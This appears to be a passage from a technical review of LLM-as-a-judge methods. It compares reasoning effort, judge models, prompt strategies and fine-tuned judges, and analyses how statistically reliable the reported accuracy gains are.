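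The three judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all cheap, fast models. Each judged one criterion per call and wrote an explanation with its verdict. The table shows their accuracy in per cent at default effort. For the seven panels with levels, a verdict counts as correct only if it matches the average human rating, rounded to a whole level. The last column shows how often a single human rater matched the average of the others.

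| Panel | Text judged | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Chemistry answers (met or not met) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| HealthBench | Chatbot replies on health (met or not met) | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| ELLIPSE | Essays by language learners | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| FED-Turn | Single dialogue turns | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole dialogues | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
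| HelpSteer2 | Assistant replies | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| USR-TC | Replies in topical conversations | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| USR-PC | Replies by invented personas | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

#### Medium and high effort

The first runs used the providers' default effort, which is medium for Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek's default was unclear, but its token use was close to that of high effort. Eight days later, the team repeated all the checks at high effort and also ran DeepSeek at medium. The table shows the cost of the extra effort.

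| Judge | Effort levels compared | Reasoning tokens per check | Cost of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Default (medium) and high | 100 → 178 | $1.84 → $2.30 |
| Gemini | Default (medium) and high | 596 → 1,775 | $20.59 → $42.77 |
| DeepSeek | Medium and high | 631 → 920 | $4.44 → $5.90 |

High effort also took longer. Luna needed 21 minutes instead of 14 for the whole set, and Gemini 56 instead of 16.

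High reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy compared with the default runs. Across three judges and nine panels, it raised accuracy in 12 of 27 cases and lowered it in 15. No judge's average over the nine panels moved by more than half a point. Only Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on the essays remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Neither panel with met-or-not-met criteria showed a significant change.

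For Luna and DeepSeek, the extra effort seems to have changed verdicts little more than a repeat run would. Rao and Callison-Burch reran about a tenth of the material at default effort. Luna's verdicts matched those from its first run 83.6% of the time on the repeat and 83.7% at high effort. DeepSeek's matched 80.4% and 78.9% of the time. Gemini's matched 97.0% of the time on the repeat and 94.0% at high effort, so effort did change some of its verdicts, though not reliably for the better.

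#### Higher-priced models

The team then kept the default effort and replaced each judge with another model from the same company: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Terra cost about eight times as much as Luna, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as the Flash model. DeepSeek's two models cost about the same.

The study measures the benefit against two fixed baselines, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These "decision models" return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any reasoning. The table counts the significant differences in each set of 27 comparisons.

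| LLM judges | Better than Jev | Worse than Jev | Better than the Decider | Worse than the Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| High effort | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Higher-priced models | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The higher-priced models did slightly better by this count, but high effort did not improve results. On HelpSteer2, however, the best cheap judge did better than all three expensive ones. For Google and DeepSeek, the expensive model was also the older one, so a higher price did not necessarily mean a stronger judge.

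The choice between judges in the same price class mattered more. At default effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Luna by more than 15 points on the essays and on HelpSteer2, and by 9 on HealthBench, but Luna led by 4 on LFQA.

#### Errors that more reasoning leaves in place

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of the seven panels with levels. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time at default effort, 97.2% at high effort and 94.8% with the higher-priced models. Independent errors would have matched only about half the time. Jev writes no reasoning and makes the same mistakes, so too little reasoning is unlikely to be the cause.

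The cause may be different for the essays. Human raters put 36.3% of the essay scores at levels 4 and 5, while Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch offer three possible explanations. The raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how many errors a top grade allows, the judges may share habits from training, or the judges may tend to avoid the top levels. In each case, a judge that thinks for longer would still apply the wrong standard.

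The labels also limit how much extra reasoning effort can improve a judge's accuracy. Nearly half of the essay ratings fall exactly between two levels before rounding. On HelpSteer2, always giving the same level is right 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the LLM judges. The larger gain from effort on JudgeBench does not contradict this study, because JudgeBench's right answers are objective and its lowest effort setting is further from the highest than medium is.

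The shared errors also limit how well it works to have Jev decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. This usually matched the accuracy of the best LLM judge at less than half the cost. But with the cheap LLM judges, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the team picked the cutoff after seeing the results.

### Do rules, metrics and references still help?

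The direct test would run one judge with and without rules, each with reasoning on and off. The same design would work for self-generated metrics and for references. None of the studies above reports such a test. Jayarao and colleagues give results for rubrics, references, examples and voting only with thinking off. Liu and colleagues ran o1-mini only with the rules, and Rao and Callison-Burch used the same criterion texts at every effort level.

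In his April 2026 RewardBench 2 study, Lail set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" and left the effect of reasoning for later work. He argues that keeping the setting constant does not bias his comparisons. That is right for judges without extended reasoning, but the gains from his one-sentence criteria and from repeated scoring may be smaller or larger for judges that use it.

Partial evidence suggests that some strategies will remain useful. A rule that ranks the criterion above other qualities gives the judge information it can't reliably infer by reasoning, as the safety rubric did. References should remain useful when they contain a fact the judge can't derive, as in *Judges Follow the Reference*, where longer thinking didn't make up for their absence. A reference the judge writes itself is more likely to become redundant, because a reasoning judge can solve the problem before it replies.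 But it does so after reading both candidate answers, and GPT-4 tended to copy mistakes from the answers on math questions when it worked in that order.

It is hardest to predict whether metrics will help a reasoning judge. The judge may list an instruction's requirements without a separate call, but no one has checked whether it lists the one that matters. Voting may still help on coding records, as it did for most of the judges that Peng and colleagues tested, nearly all of which reasoned at length. Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear gain from judging each criterion in a separate call instead of the whole rubric in one call.

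For the password question, a user could start with the priority rule and the provider's default effort, since the rule adds only a few tokens. High effort is worth testing when a criterion requires calculation or several steps of checking. If the judge still fails at high effort, the user should first check whether the prompt states the standard the human labelers used.

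## Which judge models benefit

Most of the gains described so far were measured on one base model or averaged over many, so a user can't tell from them whether a strategy will help their own model. Tests that run the same strategies on several models give a better idea.

### Six judges on LLMBar

The table shows accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in per cent, for all six judges that Zeng and colleagues tested. Every column after the first includes the rules.

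| Judge | Bare prompt | Rules | Metrics added | Reference added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 39.0 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 32.0 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 38.9 |

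No single addition helped every judge. The rules lowered accuracy for the June version of ChatGPT, and Falcon did slightly worse with metrics or a reference than with the rules alone. But two combinations improved on the bare prompt for all six judges. The rules with metrics raised accuracy by 2.6 to 8.9 points, and the rules with metrics and a reference raised it by 3.7 to 10.8.

For some weak judges, a higher score did not mean better judgment. When the March version of ChatGPT received metrics and a reference in addition to the rules, its accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the share of pairs it got right in both orders fell from about 16% to 12%. Its verdicts had become more erratic, which is enough by itself to raise a score that starts below 50%. PaLM 2 did improve, with the share of pairs it got right in both orders rising from about 51% to 57%.

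Zeng and colleagues write that the combination improves all the models on the natural pairs too. Their tables support this for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the June version of ChatGPT, but Llama 2 fell from 77.0% with the bare prompt to 76.0%, a difference of two verdicts, and the March version of ChatGPT fell from 82.5% to 80.0%. Falcon, which they left out of their main results because of its position bias, fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

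The scoring format also suited some models better than others. When ChatGPT rated each answer separately from 0 to 9, it gave both answers the same score on 41–54% of pairs, depending on the group. Adding the rules made ChatGPT's ties more common in four of the five groups but made GPT-4's ties less common. Zeng and colleagues therefore dropped ChatGPT from their main test of scoring.

### Where weaker models gain more

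Liu and colleagues measured how much each of their 25 open models could gain from a well-chosen strategy. For each dataset, they took the model's highest accuracy with any of the 14 other strategies and subtracted its accuracy with the plain prompt with rules:

gain = highest accuracy with another strategy − accuracy with the plain prompt

The table gives these gains in percentage points for seven of the models, ordered from weakest to strongest. The second column is accuracy with the plain prompt, averaged over the four datasets.

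| Judge | Plain prompt | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.1 | 23.5 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 69.9 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
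| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Models with lower starting accuracy tended to gain more, but the relationship was moderate (rank correlation −0.455) and had clear exceptions. Yi 1.5 9B, for example, ranked in the middle but gained the least.

Weaker models tend to gain more partly because they have more errors to correct. Mistral 7B gained 9.4 points and Llama 3.1 405B gained 3.2, but these gains are similar as shares of each model's errors, at about 23% and 21%.

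The gains are also larger than a user should expect, because Liu and colleagues picked the best strategy for each dataset after seeing the results. Llama 3.1 405B did best with a different strategy on each of the natural, adversarial and InstruSum sets. To get the full gain, a user would have to know in advance what kind of pair they were judging.

On the adversarial pairs, which test whether a judge follows the criterion instead of favoring polish, the 15 mid-ranked models gained the most, in contrast to the pattern above. They gained 11.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the five strongest models and 4.7 for the five weakest. Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing. It was right on only 42.5% of the natural pairs, so it probably can't tell whether an answer follows an instruction, and a better prompt can't give it that ability.

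Mid-strength models seem able to spot flaws but let polish outweigh them. This fits the explanations that Jeong and colleagues read from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often described the flaw in an answer and then chose that answer anyway. Such judges have the most to gain from a strategy that puts more weight on the instruction. The strongest models are already less easily swayed by polish, although Qwen2.5 72B still gained 13.6 points.

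### Choosing a strategy and choosing a model

Liu and colleagues ranked all 15 strategies separately for their ten strongest and ten weakest judge models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.807 but differed near the top. PRePair, which analyzes each answer in a separate call before comparing them, was clearly the best strategy for the weak models, while the strong models did better with metrics and a reference.

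Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they took the best score any model reached with each strategy on each dataset and averaged the four scores. Metrics with a reference averaged 86.9%, as did a self-generated reference alone. PRePair, which has the best average over all 25 models, came seventh with 85.8%, and the plain prompt reached 84.8%.

Judging by general aspects (in one call or several), listing fine differences, and debating (in one round or two) took the last five places by both average and best score. Users can probably skip these strategies when a judge must follow a stated criterion, whatever the base model, but should test the better strategies on the model they plan to use.

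The difference at the top is probably due in part to each strategy correcting a different weakness. PRePair helps most when the rival answer easily distracts the judge. Metrics and references depend on what the judge can write itself, and a strong model will more often write the right question or answer.

The ranking of the models barely depended on the strategy. The ranking of the 25 models with the plain prompt had a correlation of 0.983 with their ranking by average accuracy over all 15 strategies. Average accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 84.2% across models but only from 60.8% to 67.9% across strategies. Even with the best strategy for each dataset, Mistral 7B would average about 69%, far below Llama 3.1 405B with the plain prompt.

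A much newer study had a similar result. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect, under several prompt designs and rating scales. The choice of model caused more variation in the verdicts than any other factor. The judges marked 96.5% of the answers correctly on average, so a better prompt could improve little on these tasks. The tasks also did not make judges choose between a polished answer and a correct one.

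A user who can afford a stronger model should therefore usually switch models before trying a more elaborate prompt. One plain prompt is enough to compare the candidate models, since their ranking would probably be much the same with another prompt.

### When average scores hide changed verdicts

Some strong judges appear to ignore changes in the prompt. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests seven judges on university-level mathematical proofs, once with a general expert rubric and once with a course-specific one. Each judge's average scores for each model's proofs looked very similar under both rubrics. The paper concludes that the judges' own scoring habits outweigh the rubric.

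That conclusion may be too strong, because individual verdicts can move in both directions while the average stays the same. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a prompt for rating how complete a summary is changed about 30% of the scores by one point, yet overall agreement with human raters remained largely stable. A stable average is enough for someone who only needs to rank models, but less reassuring for someone who uses each verdict to accept or reject an answer.

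### One added sentence, opposite effects

Peng and colleagues tested how small changes in wording affect verdicts on RuVerBench by adding a short strict or flexible instruction to the end of their default prompt. The strict version allows a positive verdict only if the output meets the criterion explicitly and completely, and tells the judge to answer negatively if the evidence is implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version tells the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning.

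Six models judged a fifth of the test. The table lists them by coding score on the full test, followed by the change in balanced accuracy, in points, from the default prompt.

| Judge | Coding score | Coding: flexible | Coding: strict | Reports: flexible | Reports: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
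| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

On coding records, the strict sentence raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to changes in the prompt, but the table only partly supports this. The two weakest judges had the largest score changes on coding records, but Kimi, the strongest of the six, had the third largest. On research reports, Kimi's score changed most and Qwen3.5 27B's changed least.

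Model strength is more closely related to whether a judge's score rises or falls than to how much it changes. On coding records, the strict sentence lowered the scores of the three strongest judges and raised those of the three weakest.

These numbers are uncertain because the sample is as small as in the voting test. The planning category may contain only about three violations, and one changed verdict would move the overall coding score by about four points. Random variation between runs can't explain the large changes, though, because repeated runs with a fixed prompt varied by a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points.

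#### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

The effects are probably opposite because some judges are stricter by default than others. Peng and colleagues examined the incorrect verdicts of three models. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

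A sentence that asks for more strictness should help a lenient judge and harm one that is already strict. Suppose a lenient judge recognises 95% of met criteria and catches 60% of violations, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. If the sentence changes these rates to 90% and 80%, balanced accuracy rises to 85%. A stricter judge might start at 85% and 90%, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. If the same sentence changes its rates to 70% and 94%, balanced accuracy falls to 82%.

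In the password example, a lenient judge may pass the four-step answer because the answer's first sentence would be enough on its own. The strict sentence gives that judge a reason to fail it. A judge that already adds its own requirements might use the strict sentence to fail the one-sentence answer for not saying how long the emailed link stays valid.

This explanation is an inference, because the three models whose errors Peng and colleagues read were not among the six in the wording test. It fits GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5 27B on coding records, where they did better with the strict sentence and worse with the flexible one, as lenient judges should. It also fits Kimi and GLM-5.1 on research reports, where they did better with the flexible sentence and worse with the strict one. It doesn't explain why Kimi, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with both sentences on coding records. Perhaps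 the default prompt already had them near the right balance between strict and lenient.

The changes may also have been smaller for reports because their default prompt already tells the judge to accept equivalent wording and to reject answers that only partly address the criterion. Both added sentences mostly repeat these instructions.

A model's strictness can also vary by task. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. Users therefore need to check whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on each task. They can do this by counting, on a small labeled set, how many violations the judge passes and how many met criteria it fails. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

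A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. Pan and colleagues tested four judges and found that GPT-4o was right on only 67.0% of requirements about form and 61.3% of those about the order of items. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the most even results across types. All four judges had trouble assessing format structure and whether an answer stays in an assigned role. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with fixed rules in code, which would avoid differences between judges.

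### Models trained to judge

Some developers fine-tune a model on thousands of example verdicts to make a dedicated judge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such judges still respond to prompting. It covers JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which have 7 or 13 billion parameters and derive from Meta's early LLaMA models.

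The table shows percentage accuracy on the JudgeLM and PandaLM test sets. "Examples" means the prompt included two to four solved cases from the training data. Auto-J's normal prompt already asks for reasoning. GPT-4 was not run with either addition on the JudgeLM set because it had produced that set's labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM set: plain | Reasoning first | Examples | PandaLM set: plain | Reasoning first | Examples |
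|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 41.1 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | – | 76.2 | 72.2 | – | 68.4 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 72.6 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | – | – | 75.8 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

Neither addition improved any of the fine-tuned judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept using the output format from their training and did not write the reasoning requested in the new prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help them.

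Reasoning improved the general models by a large margin, as Huang and colleagues write. They say the same of examples, but examples lowered GPT-4's score by almost 11 points on the PandaLM set and ChatGPT's by three points on the JudgeLM set.

Huang and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about a single criterion, such as whether a text contains made-up facts or toxic language. On four datasets, both judges were 0.3 to 4.1 points less accurate with these specific prompts than with the original general ones. They conclude that the judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions. But on a fifth dataset, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer of two answers from 71.8% to 86.9%, which is evidence against such a broad claim.

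They argue that these limits arise because fine-tuning on a single task turns a model into a classifier for that task. To test this, they used the same data to train a text classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. It came close to the large judges on most of the test sets, so the ability to follow new instructions probably adds little to these judges' performance.

The fine-tuned judges also did poorly on LLMBar. Their accuracy averaged between 25% and 31% across the four adversarial groups, so they usually preferred the more polished answer.

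Training doesn't always have this effect. The 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus gained 12 points on the adversarial pairs when Zeng and colleagues gave it a reference answer from GPT-4. The reference may have helped because Prometheus's input format has an optional place for one.

The other result comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested OffsetBias, a judge fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. It scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 43.6% for the original model. The best of the other 14 strategies raised the original model's score only to 61.5%. By contrast, Prometheus 2 scored 37.3%, below the 58.9% of Mixtral 8x7B, the model it is based on. Training can evidently reduce a judge's preference for polish more than prompting can, or make it worse, probably depending on which answers are rewarded in training.

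For fine-tuned judges that don't respond to prompt changes, Huang and colleagues propose estimating the judge's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each word, then sending the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4, a general model. Averaged over four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's score from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 that GPT-4 scored alone, with half the GPT-4 calls. However, JudgeLM may still make confident mistakes on a criterion it never learned to apply.

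### Moving a prompt to another model

Many teams tune a prompt on one judge and later replace the model, but the prompt may not work as well on the new one. *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots give in to users over several turns, tuned its judge prompts on two models and cautions that other models may agree less with human labels when given the same prompts. It doesn't measure how much agreement drops, but it provides 1,000 labeled conversations that others can use to adapt a new judge.

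*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) measures how well prompts transfer between models, though for solving chess puzzles rather than judging. It optimized a prompt for each of eight models and tested each prompt, unchanged, on the other seven. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 improved all seven by 0.2 to 3.1 points, including models much stronger than Jev 1.13. The prompt optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse. At least on this task, a large gain on one model is a poor guide to whether a prompt will work on another.

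Differences in strictness can also make prompts transfer better in one direction than the other. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimized prompts for models that answer legal questions, using scores from either a lenient judge (Qwen3 32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Prompts tuned on the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than prompts tuned on the strict judge did to the lenient one. These prompts tell a model how to answer, so the finding doesn't apply directly to a judge's own prompt, but it does show that two judges can reward different habits on the same task.

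Prompts that tell a judge what should count have helped more than one model. The criteria that Li and colleagues derived from GPT-4o's mistakes also helped Qwen2.5 72B, and LLMBar's rules helped five of six judges. RuVerBench's strict and flexible sentences, which adjust how much evidence a judge requires, had opposite effects on different models.

When replacing a judge, a user could therefore keep the statement of the criterion and retest any instructions meant to correct the old model's habits. For the password question, "The answer must be exactly one sentence long. Check this first" should remain useful. A sentence such as "If in doubt, answer 'not met'" should stay only if the new judge passes too many answers that violate the criterion when tested without it.

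## How reliable the reported gains are

A reported gain can be larger than the one a user will get. The test may have too few cases, or researchers may have picked the best of many results. The strategy may suit the test because the same people designed both, or it may help on only one kind of data. Any gain is also an average over many verdicts, so it gives little assurance about a single one.

### Sampling error on 319 pairs

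LLMBar's adversarial pairs are a sample of the pairs the team could have collected. The standard error estimates how much an accuracy would typically vary between samples of the same size. For accuracy p on n cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 81% on 319 pairs has a standard error of 2.2 points if each pair counts once. LLMBar has two verdicts per pair, one for each order of the answers. GPT-4's two verdicts differ on only 9% of pairs, so the second adds little information and lowers the standard error only to 2.0 points. The published average gives equal weight to four groups, two of which have fewer than 50 pairs, and this raises the standard error back to 2.2 points.

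If each strategy had judged its own separate sample, the standard error of the difference between two strategies would be about 3 points, and a difference would have to exceed about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Of GPT-4's results, only the 7.7-point gain from adding the rules to the bare prompt is that large. The further gains from metrics (1.2 points), a reference (1.8) and both together (2.0) are smaller than the standard error of one strategy's accuracy.

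But that test is too strict, because every strategy judged the same pairs. A pair that GPT-4 gets right with both prompts says nothing about which prompt is better, and neither does one it gets wrong with both. Only the changed verdicts matter. Suppose a new prompt corrects b verdicts and spoils c. If the two prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the result is significant roughly when:

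|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

The same net gain can therefore be strong or weak evidence that a prompt helps. A prompt that corrects six verdicts and introduces no new errors gives a significant result on an exact version of this test (p = 0.03). A prompt that corrects 23 and introduces 17 new errors also gains six, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time.

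Zeng and colleagues publish totals but not the number of changed verdicts. The formula gives the largest number of changes at which each result would still hold, and the table lists these limits for GPT-4's 638 adversarial verdicts.

| Change to the prompt | Net change in right verdicts | Most changed verdicts for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules added to the bare prompt | +63 | Any number |
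| Metrics added to the rules | +15 | 58 |
| Reference added to the rules | +11 | 31 |
| Metrics and reference added to the rules | +22 | 125 |
| Chain of thought added to the rules | −25 | 162 |
| Swap and synthesize instead of the rules alone | −3 | Never significant |

These limits assume that the two verdicts on a pair change independently. If they always change together, the limits fall by half, but the gain from the rules is still too large to look like chance. GPT-4 gave 184 wrong verdicts with the bare prompt and 121 with the rules, which is a net gain of 63 from at most 305 changed verdicts.

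The reference would have to change fewer than 5% of the verdicts, which is unlikely because it adds a new text to the prompt. The loss from chain of thought and the gain from combining metrics with a reference are plausible but unproven.

Liu and colleagues averaged over 25 models, which removes much of the noise from any one model but not the noise from the pairs, because all 25 models judged the same 319 pairs.

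### Sampling error on coding records

Peng and colleagues tested voting and extra prompt wording on a fifth of RuVerBench, which leaves about 169 coding checks. They report balanced accuracy, and half of that score depends on only about 29 violations. For a judge that recognises 90% of met criteria and catches 70% of violations, the standard error of balanced accuracy is about 4.4 points. For plain accuracy of 85%, it would be 2.7 points.

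The largest gain from voting, 4.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash with seven votes, is about one standard error. The strict sentence changed some scores by much more, raising Qwen3.5 27B's by 11.8 points and lowering Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These comparisons are also paired, so their significance depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Each additional violation caught adds about 1.7 points, so Qwen's gain could come from catching a net seven more violations. If Qwen caught seven more and missed none that it had caught before, the gain is significant (p = 0.02). If it caught nine more and missed two that it had caught before, the gain narrowly misses significance (p = 0.07).

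Peng and colleagues reported that scores varied across repeated runs by a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. They repeated the same checks each time, so this figure measures the judge's randomness but not how much the score would change with different checks.

### Picking the best result afterwards

When researchers try many strategies and report the best one, part of its lead is luck. Suppose 14 strategies are exactly as good as the plain prompt, and chance typically moves each measured accuracy by 2 points, independently of the others. The best of the 14 will score about 3.4 points above the plain prompt on average.

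The gains that Liu and colleagues report for each model's best strategy are maxima of this kind. For each dataset, the table compares the average of those gains with the gain from the single strategy that did best across all 25 models. Gains are in points over the prompt with rules, and the averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Pairs | Best strategy picked for each model | Best single strategy for all models |
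|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | +6.9 | +2.4 (one call per quality aspect) |
| Adversarial | 319 | +9.5 | +8.3 (PRePair) |
| MT-Bench | 200 | +3.5 | +1.8 (one call per quality aspect) |
| InstruSum | 411 | +2.0 | +0.2 (swap and synthesize) |

Choosing the best strategy for each model after seeing the results gives an average gain of 5.5 points over the four datasets. PRePair, the best single strategy overall, gained 1.7 points. Some of the gap is real, because models differ in which strategy suits them, and some is luck. The two can't be separated in this study because strategies were chosen and scored on the same pairs. A user can separate them by choosing a strategy on one half of a labeled set and measuring its gain on the other half.

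The 82.8% that Zeng and colleagues report for GPT-4 is also the highest score among eight prompts that include the rules. It is 2.0 points above the score for the rules alone, a gap about as large as chance could produce.

Lail tested a blend of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scores on held-out data. A single tuned number sets when the weight shifts from the small model to the large one. With the best value of that number on the full data, the blend reached 83.2%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.4 alone with eight scores per answer. When he tuned the number on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, the blend reached 80.2%.

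He concludes that the tuning fitted the original questions too closely. That is probably part of it, but the held-out set has only about 343 questions and a standard error of 2.2 points, so a drop of 3.0 could also mean that those questions were harder. The 81.5% comes from the full data, and he doesn't report GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same 343 questions, which would be the fair comparison. A second blend, which added his one-sentence criteria and calibration examples, scored 84.8% on about 348 held-out questions, above the 82.6% that the same prompts reached without blending on the full data. He advises caution about that result as well. The two held-out tests point in opposite directions, which mostly shows that 350 questions are too few to measure differences of this size.

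The results for his one-sentence criteria are more reliable because he fixed the wording before the first run. Liu and colleagues wrote some of their prompts themselves and repeatedly refined them to get the best performance from each strategy. They acknowledge that testing several wordings of each would give more stable results.

### Rules and test from the same team

LLMBar's team wrote both the rules and the test, and the rules restate the standard the team used to label the pairs. GPT-4's 7.7-point gain therefore measures the effect of telling the judge the labeling standard. The rules may not have that advantage on a test built by someone else.

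Lail's sentences have the same advantage in a weaker form, since each restates what its RewardBench 2 category tests.

There is little independent evidence that LLMBar's rules help. Liu and colleagues used them on two datasets from other sources, but every run in their main comparison included the rules, and they never ran the same prompt without them. GPT-4o did better with their prompt than with three popular benchmark prompts on InstruSum, but worse on MT-Bench, which suggests that the rules help when an instruction sets a specific requirement.

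ChatGPT's gains over the bare prompt are probably too high because of how the pairs were filtered. The filter removed the pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly. The four ChatGPT judges used for this came from AlpacaFarm, as did the design of LLMBar's bare prompt, so the remaining pairs over-represent cases where that style of prompt fails with ChatGPT. Almost any change of prompt should recover some of them. GPT-4's gains are less affected, because the filter did not use its judgments.

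The filter doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because the adversarial pairs evidently mislead other judges too. Zeng and colleagues also tested three small models that score or compare answers and took no part in the filtering, two reward models from AlpacaFarm and a preference model called SteamSHP. These chose the right answer on 64–70% of the natural pairs but only 31–38% of the adversarial ones.

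### Gains that appear on one dataset

Zeng and colleagues compared the bare prompt with their best combination of strategies on FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench, three older collections of human preferences. They used four base models and took 200 random pairs each from LLMEval² and MT-Bench. The judges' scores on these collections were about the same across models and prompts, but they differed widely on the adversarial pairs.

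They take this as evidence that LLMBar is the better test. Noisy labels could hide a real gain. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two judges is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% wrong labels, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 6, and the standard error of each judge's accuracy on 200 pairs is about 3 points. FairEval's annotators averaged 71.7% accuracy, so this much noise is realistic.

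The strategies may instead correct only one kind of error, the preference for polish, and so help little where the more polished response is also the better one. The results from Liu and colleagues support this, because the gains were missing even on InstruSum, where all annotators agreed on every pair. Of the 14 alternatives to the plain prompt, seven were significantly better on the adversarial pairs and seven on the natural pairs. One was significantly better on MT-Bench and none on InstruSum, where nine were significantly worse. No strategy gained more than 0.6 points on average across the three non-adversarial datasets.

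The difficulty of the pairs may explain why the gains were larger on the adversarial set. For each pair, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of all their judges' verdicts that were right. In three of the datasets, most pairs were fairly easy, and a small portion were so hard that nearly every judge got them wrong, while the adversarial set had mostly medium difficulty at its peak. Strategies can't differ much on pairs that almost every judge gets right or almost every judge gets wrong, so a set with many pairs of medium difficulty will show larger gains. The adversarial set is therefore better at detecting differences between strategies, but its gains overstate what a user would see on ordinary material.

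This probably also helps explain why the adversarial set ranked the 375 judges differently from the other three datasets.

Lail's results come from one benchmark and one family of models. His scoring calls averaged only about 576 tokens of input, while the average coding record in RuVerBench has 49,400, and he leaves open whether his gains hold for long texts.

### How far to trust one verdict

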